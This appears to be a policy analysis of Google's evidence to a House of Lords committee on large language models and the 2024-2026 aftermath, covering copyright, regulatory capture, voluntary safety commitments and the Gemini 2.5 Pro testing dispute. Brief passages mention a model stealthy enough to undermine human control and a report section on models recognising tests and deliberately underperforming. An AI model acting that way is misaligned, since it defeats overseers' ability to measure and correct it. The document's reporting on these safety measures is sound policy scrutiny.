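The committee drew largely on Google's rivals and critics in its discussion of regulatory capture, the danger that rules come to serve the companies they govern. It cited nothing from Google's written or oral evidence. The only direct reference to Google's position is a footnote to a Bloomberg article whose headline quotes the head of Google DeepMind calling Meta's criticisms "preposterous".

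The committee thought regulatory capture could happen through lobbying or, more innocently, when officials lack technical knowledge and come to depend on a small group of private experts. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against a "government-protected cartel" justified by speculative claims about risk. Neil Lawrence, whose Cambridge chair is named after DeepMind, saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". The committee listed the Frontier Model Forum, which Google had helped to found, as one sign of growing private influence, but did not accuse Google of anything improper.

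The report concluded that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing" and recommended that officials measure how new policies affect competition, invite outside criticism, improve their own technical knowledge, and publish proposed standards for consultation. These precautions are sensible even if every warning from Google was sincere, because a true claim about danger can still lead to a rule that only rich companies can follow. They also matter for the committee's own plan for mandatory tests, since the companies with the most testing expertise were among those the tests would govern.

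### Catastrophic and existential risk

Google and the committee appear to have agreed about the risk of catastrophes. The committee defined these as events that kill more than 1,000 people in the UK or cause tens of billions of pounds in damage. It found them unlikely within three years but thought nobody could rule them out. It cited LLM0095 for this view, along with evidence from OpenAI, Microsoft and the government.

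Ghahramani had offered no warning signs of a catastrophe. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed to the committee that there were no agreed indicators. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of how a catastrophe might happen and what the warning signs would be.

The committee cited no evidence from Google on existential risk, meaning a threat to human life worldwide. It judged this almost certain not to happen within three years and highly unlikely within ten, and called wider concerns "exaggerated". The committee seems more confident in its ten-year judgement than some of its evidence warrants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought that LLMs could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20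 years to fix such shortcomings. The committee also mentioned surveys that put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10 per cent, which is consistent with "highly unlikely" but still a good reason to prepare.

### Copyright

The committee disagreed with Google most clearly over training data. Ghahramani had described the law in this area as still evolving. The committee accepted that applying the law was complex but thought it clear in principle that technology firms should not use other people's work for commercial gain without permission or payment. It gave the government until spring 2024 to resolve the dispute through voluntary talks led by the Intellectual Property Office. If that failed, the government should prepare to settle it, with new legislation if necessary.

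The committee left room for Google's preferred solution, saying that the code of practice being discussed in those talks had to give creators full control over their rights, "whether on an opt-in or opt-out basis". But it took seriously an objection from DMG Media, the publisher of the *Daily Mail*, that publishers cannot always tell whether a crawler is collecting pages for a search engine or for AI training, and are reluctant to block one that may bring them readers. The committee wanted developers to state the purpose of their crawlers, partly to stop large firms from exploiting their dominance of a neighbouring market. It named no company, but the description fits Google, which, according to Ghahramani, already offered publishers a separate opt-out for Bard.

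The committee also wanted the code to let rightsholders check training data, which Ghahramani and Andrulis had both called difficult. It contrasted their view with that of PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters and argued that developers had designed these products and should have built in record-keeping from the start. That is a fair argument about who should be responsible for the problem, but it doesn't show that a complete record is technically possible. The committee did not say how detailed the check should be, so a simpler record might have satisfied it.

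### The government's response and the Lords debate

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, replied in a letter of 17 April 2024, and Parliament published the UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024) on 2 May. In her letter, Donelan (2024) wrote that "key players" endorsed the government's strategy, and named Google DeepMind first. This endorsement was an odd thing to cite to a committee that had just warned about ministers' closeness to AI companies. It doesn't show that the companies had captured the policy, but it can't reassure anyone who fears they might have.

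In its response, the government pointed to a bill that would give the Competition and Markets Authority stronger powers over digital markets, but it did not make competition an explicit objective of AI policy. On regulatory capture, it described how the AI Safety Institute handled its researchers' conflicts of interest but did not take up the committee's broader proposals, such as measuring the effect of new standards on competition. It promised that any limits on highly capable open models would be "nuanced" and targeted, which was close to both Google's position and the committee's.

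The government accepted that the developers of the most powerful systems might eventually need binding rules, but said it would not risk stifling innovation by "rushing to legislate" before it understood the evidence. This left Google and the other developers with voluntary commitments for the time being. On copyright, Donelan said only that she and the culture secretary were looking closely at the issue and wanted both industries to grow in partnership.

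Baroness Stowell was dissatisfied with the government's response and wrote back on 2 May, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to Large Language Models report* (2024). She repeated the demand for an explicit competition objective and wanted officials to build it into the design and review of new policies and standards. She called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", and said its reluctance to act amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices". She argued that delay was not neutral, because companies could go on training models on disputed material while ministers waited.

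The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, almost ten months after its publication. By then a Labour government had replaced the one in which Donelan served, and Lord Vallance of Balham responded for it, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Stowell moved only that the House take note of the report, so peers could agree to the motion without endorsing mandatory tests, a competition objective or any change to copyright law.

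## What became of these positions, 2024 to 2026

By the time the Lords debated the report, Google had made promises about safety testing that were still voluntary but more specific than anything Ghahramani had offered the committee. Over the next two years, MPs and peers asked less about Google's views and more about whether it had kept those promises.

### The Seoul commitments and the Frontier Safety Framework

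Britain and South Korea hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit in May 2024. Google and 15 other firms signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) there, and the UK government published the document on 21 May. The firms agreed to assess the risks of frontier models before deploying them and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Each firm would set thresholds for the risks it considered intolerable without safeguards, and would not deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. In Commitment VIII, the firms agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risk.

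Nobody could enforce these promises, and the earlier ones had a mixed record. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024. According to that report, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had yet to give the British institute that access.

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the commitments. According to Google DeepMind, three revisions followed, the latest on 17 April 2026. In 2023 the company had described a scheme for sorting models by risk but had published no thresholds. It now has some, which it calls critical capability levels. To define one, staff work out how a model could lead to severe harm, then ask what the model would have to be capable of at a minimum. The current version, Google's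 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), contains five:

| Area | What a model at the critical level can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ |
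| AI research: acceleration | Speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research: automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND that describes how well a developer protects its model weights from theft. Google added a level, "2+", with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

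Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. Testers give the model additional tools and computing power to find out what a determined user could get from it. Google also sets alert thresholds that a model is meant to cross before it reaches a critical level, because the model may improve between rounds of tests. If a model reaches a critical level, staff add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body has to agree before the release goes ahead.

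In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One applies to a model stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that Google could not rule out that it would undermine human control. Ghahramani had not raised this danger with the committee.

The framework is an advance on 2023 because an outsider can now argue that a particular model has reached a particular level. But the levels are descriptions rather than test scores, and Google accepts that applying them often involves subjective judgement. Google can also consider other companies' releases, and may conclude that its own model adds little risk if a rival's equally capable model has few safeguards. That is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Google writes that some safeguards do much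 less good unless the whole industry adopts them, which is a strong argument for binding rules, though Google doesn't present it as one.

The framework also leaves decisions to the company, as the 2023 arrangements did. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but criticised the reliance on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". Google aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This does not cover cases where Google thinks it has dealt with the risk. The committee had wanted the government to see test results whether or not the risk had been dealt with.

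### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Gemini is the family of models that succeeded PaLM 2. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it claimed to beat its competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The campaign group PauseAI set out what followed in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*:

- **25 March:** Google let anyone use the model free of charge, under the label "experimental". It published nothing about safety testing.
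- **3 April:** Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental.
- **9 April:** Google told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer questions about the UK institute.
- **16 April:** Google published a model card with a "preview" version of essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing.
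- **28 April:** Google added a reference to external testers but did not name them.

The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was six pages long. According to the card, Google planned to publish a fuller technical report only once for each family of models, after the 2.5 series became generally available. That report appeared in June. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, wrote on X that this policy might leave out versions Google had fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity. He warned that such versions can behave very differently from the model they come from.

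Outside testing was the more serious issue. Google had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, as Fortune (2025) noted, so Google's silence about testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro was conspicuous. It later told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. Ghahramani had called third-party assessment "incredibly valuable", but the institute could not have found a problem with this model before the public had it.

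In July an MP asked the government whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied that she expected all signatories to "stand by their agreements". She welcomed Google's latest framework but did not say whether Google had complied. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions, has her reply on its page *Google* (2025).

On 29 August, 63 parliamentarians from Westminster and the devolved legislatures accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word. In an open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for safety reports, and name each model's outside testers, with the dates of their tests. Baroness Featherstone, who had questioned Ghahramani about copyright in 2023, signed the letter.

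Google DeepMind replied the same day. A spokesperson said that the company was meeting its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK institute, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The spokesperson had finally named the institute as a tester but did not say when it had done its testing, so the reply did not contradict what Google had told Time.

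Google's defenders correctly pointed out that the companies had promised to report on their models without saying when. Some also thought a few weeks' delay was better, since a release-day deadline might lead companies to rush their evaluations. But a report published 22 days after a model's public release is of little help to someone deciding whether to use the model before then. The delay also gave outsiders reason to wonder whether Google had finished testing in time, a doubt it could have dealt with by publishing a short summary on release day.

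The complaint about testing before release is harder to settle. Google said that it had tested the model internally, and the words "as appropriate" gave it some discretion over outside evaluations. PauseAI alleged only that Google had broken the spirit of that commitment. It had a stronger case on commitment VIII, because Google had not said whether governments were involved, even when journalists asked. Google could answer that the commitment concerns its general process rather than each model, but on that reading a company could satisfy the commitment without revealing that a government had not seen its newest model.

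Google's current rules come closer to what the letter asked for. The 2026 framework requires an assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. A free public release would not qualify for that exception, whatever Google called it.

### The December 2025 memorandum and Gemini 3

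Relations with the British government grew closer after the dispute. On 11 December 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a memorandum of understanding on safety research between Google DeepMind and the institute. The company would share models, data and ideas with the institute, and the two would publish joint work. One project studies the written reasoning some models produce before they answer, which may let people notice when a model is going wrong. Another looks at models that follow instructions correctly but still harm a user's wellbeing. A third simulates work tasks to predict AI's effects on employment.

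This was part of a wider partnership with the technology department, which also covered priority access to AI tools for British scientists and datasets for fields such as fusion energy. When a peer asked how the government would ensure proper safety evaluation, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, described the memorandum as "non-binding" (Parallel Parliament's *Google*, 2025). In February 2026 she said that the institute would receive "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This wording omits "early" from the "early or priority access" that Sunak had announced in 2023, and it doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before the public does. Three weeks later she said that work on many of the commitments was in its early phases (Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind*, 2026).

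Some evidence suggests that practice had improved more than the wording. In January 2026 an MP asked whether other companies had matched the access that Google DeepMind gave the institute to Gemini 3 before its release. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who replied, neither confirmed nor disputed that Google DeepMind had given this access. He said the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests, because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the MP was right, Google had corrected its most important failing over Gemini 2.5 Pro within eight months. But under the government's policy the public depends on the company to disclose such access, which Google had been reluctant to do in the spring of 2025.

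Isaac and Larter also named three private firms that had tested Gemini 3: Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. The parliamentarians had asked for such names, but had also wanted the dates of the tests.

### Testing in 2026

In August 2026 Google DeepMind tried out a way for outsiders to test a model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The old problem with outside tests is that a developer who receives the questions could train on them and make the next model look better than it is, while a developer who hands over the weights risks losing its most valuable property. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes putting both the model and the questions into a sealed computing environment, where cryptographic checks let each side verify that the other cannot look inside.

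AVERI, one of Google's partners in the pilot, ran the first test with unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a test with its own questions. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined's software managed the exchange.

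The method would be most useful for test questions that are dangerous to share, such as those a government uses to check whether a model can help with cyberattacks. It also makes it harder for developers to tailor a model to score well on a particular test, which Google DeepMind had raised as a problem in 2023. But Google builds Flash-Lite models for speed and low cost, and by August 2026 the 2.5 series was more than a year old. Google also runs the cloud service that provides the sealed environment. The pilot showed that the technique works on a commercial model, but it did not give anyone outside Google more say over which models are tested or when.

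A month later, on 30 September, Google said it would keep Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public for the time being because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, describes the company's testing and runs to more than 90 pages. It has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and one on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly in them. Google also concluded that some parts of AI research were becoming automated but that the whole process had not significantly accelerated.

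Critics of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card would find much more to examine here, though a longer document is not necessarily a better one. The decision to restrict Argon is also the clearest case of Google acting on the caution Ghahramani had expressed. The committee had wanted ministers to be able to order such a restriction, but Google chose this one itself and could presumably lift it at any time.

### Open models

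On 21 February 2024, less than three weeks after the committee published its report, Google released the weights of two small language models called Gemma. Google had told the committee that the proliferation of capabilities through open models was irreversible, and it acknowledged in its technical report on Gemma that this release was irreversible too. It argued that Gemma would have a negligible effect on the overall risk because larger and more capable systems were already available. Google released later generations of Gemma, including Gemma 3 in March 2025, but did not release the weights of its Gemini models.

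This is consistent with Google's call in 2023 for more guardrails on powerful open models, which did not specify how powerful was too powerful. The critical capability levels partly answer that question, since Google recommends strong protection for the weights of any model that reaches one. But the framework allows Google to accept weaker security even for such a model if it decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The levels therefore do not amount to a ban on releasing weights.

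The argument for Gemma also depends on what other developers have released. The AI Security Institute found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If Google keeps comparing its open models with what people can already download, it will be able to justify releasing steadily more capable ones, each of which might add little danger by itself. With a gap this short, keeping weights private delays the spread of a dangerous ability by months rather than years, which is useful mainly if someone uses that time to prepare.

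### Copyright

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Google again on 13 January 2026, this time for an inquiry into AI and copyright. Baroness Keeley now chaired the committee, and three of the members present had signed the letter to Hassabis. Other platforms had declined to appear. Google sent Roxanne Carter, who leads its copyright policy work. In the earlier inquiry, the committee had put its copyright questions to a researcher who said he was not an expert.

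Keeley asked whether rightsholders should be paid when AI systems use their work. Carter said Google would not pay to train on content freely available on the web, because models learn patterns in language and do not store copies. It would pay for access to material it could not otherwise get, such as archives, specialised datasets and works whose owners had opted out. She wanted Parliament to pass a commercial text and data mining exception, which would let companies copy works for computer analysis without permission. UK law already had one for non-commercial research. She thought a commercial exception would encourage more deals by making clear what Google was paying for.

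A copyright exception would remove owners' main bargaining power over anything on the open web, since nobody needs to buy a permission that the law has already given them. It might help with archives, which Google can't reach without the owner's cooperation. Ghahramani had said only that the law was still evolving, but Carter was asking Parliament to settle it in Google's favour. She called the copyright framework an important factor in the company's investment in Britain, where it had just announced plans to spend £5 billion over two years.

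Google's position on opt-outs had barely changed. Carter said that Google-Extended, the control it had introduced in 2023, let a website stay in Google Search while refusing AI training, and that the BBC and the *Financial Times* used it. This partly answers publishers' complaint that they could not block AI crawlers without losing readers. But Google had since begun to put AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. When Keeley asked whether publishers could opt out of those, Carter said that Google was still discussing this with the competition regulator. Lord Knight of Weymouth objected that robots.txt applies to whole sites, while an author's work may appear on hundreds of other people's sites. Carter replied that no reliable register of ownership existed and that licences change too often to keep one up to date.

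Viscount Colville of Culross pressed Carter on records of training data. He cited a 2020 Google paper in which researchers removed every line containing phrases such as "cookie policy" from a huge collection of web pages. He asked why Google couldn't report what the data contained if it could filter it that finely. Carter said that listing every web address would amount to summarising the internet, and that Google kept track of broad categories such as licensed or crawled content.

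Colville's example shows that software can process every page, but not that it can identify who owns each one. But Carter objected to the size of the list, which is a problem only if a person has to read it. Colville then proposed that a regulator or the AI Security Institute hold the data in a "black box" that owners could search for their own work. This would also protect Google's commercial secrets. Carter had not heard of the idea and offered to reply in writing.

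Carter was more confident about copying than Ghahramani, who had admitted that preventing a model from reproducing someone's work could be challenging. She said, without giving figures, that memorisation had been very rare and that she did not think it was still possible, because models had improved and filters caught what was left. Guy Gadney, whose company Charismatic.ai makes storytelling tools, appeared beside her and said he had certainly seen AI output that anyone would regard as infringing. He was talking about generative AI in general rather than Google, and he agreed that filters could help.

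### Regulation

Ghahramani had said that AI was too important not to regulate. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but Britain appears to have passed no general law on frontier AI by December 2026. When a peer asked in November 2025 how the government made sure companies tested their models before release, Baroness Lloyd pointed to partnerships with developers. She said the institute had tested more than 30 models and that its findings had led companies to make changes before deployment. She did not mention the mandatory tests the committee had called for. The only statute she mentioned on AI harms was the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers many chatbots once they are in use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

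Google took on more commitments outside the UK. Carter told the Lords that it had signed the EU's code of practice on AI, partly to have a voice in the debate about transparency. On 5 May 2026, the US government's testing centre announced a voluntary partnership with Google DeepMind, according to AI CERTs' *AI Policy*.

Google also joined a voluntary accord with the White House that September. On 3 December the White House said that Google and five other companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors could provide some of the independent checking that Hogarth asked for in 2023, although the companies would be hiring them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
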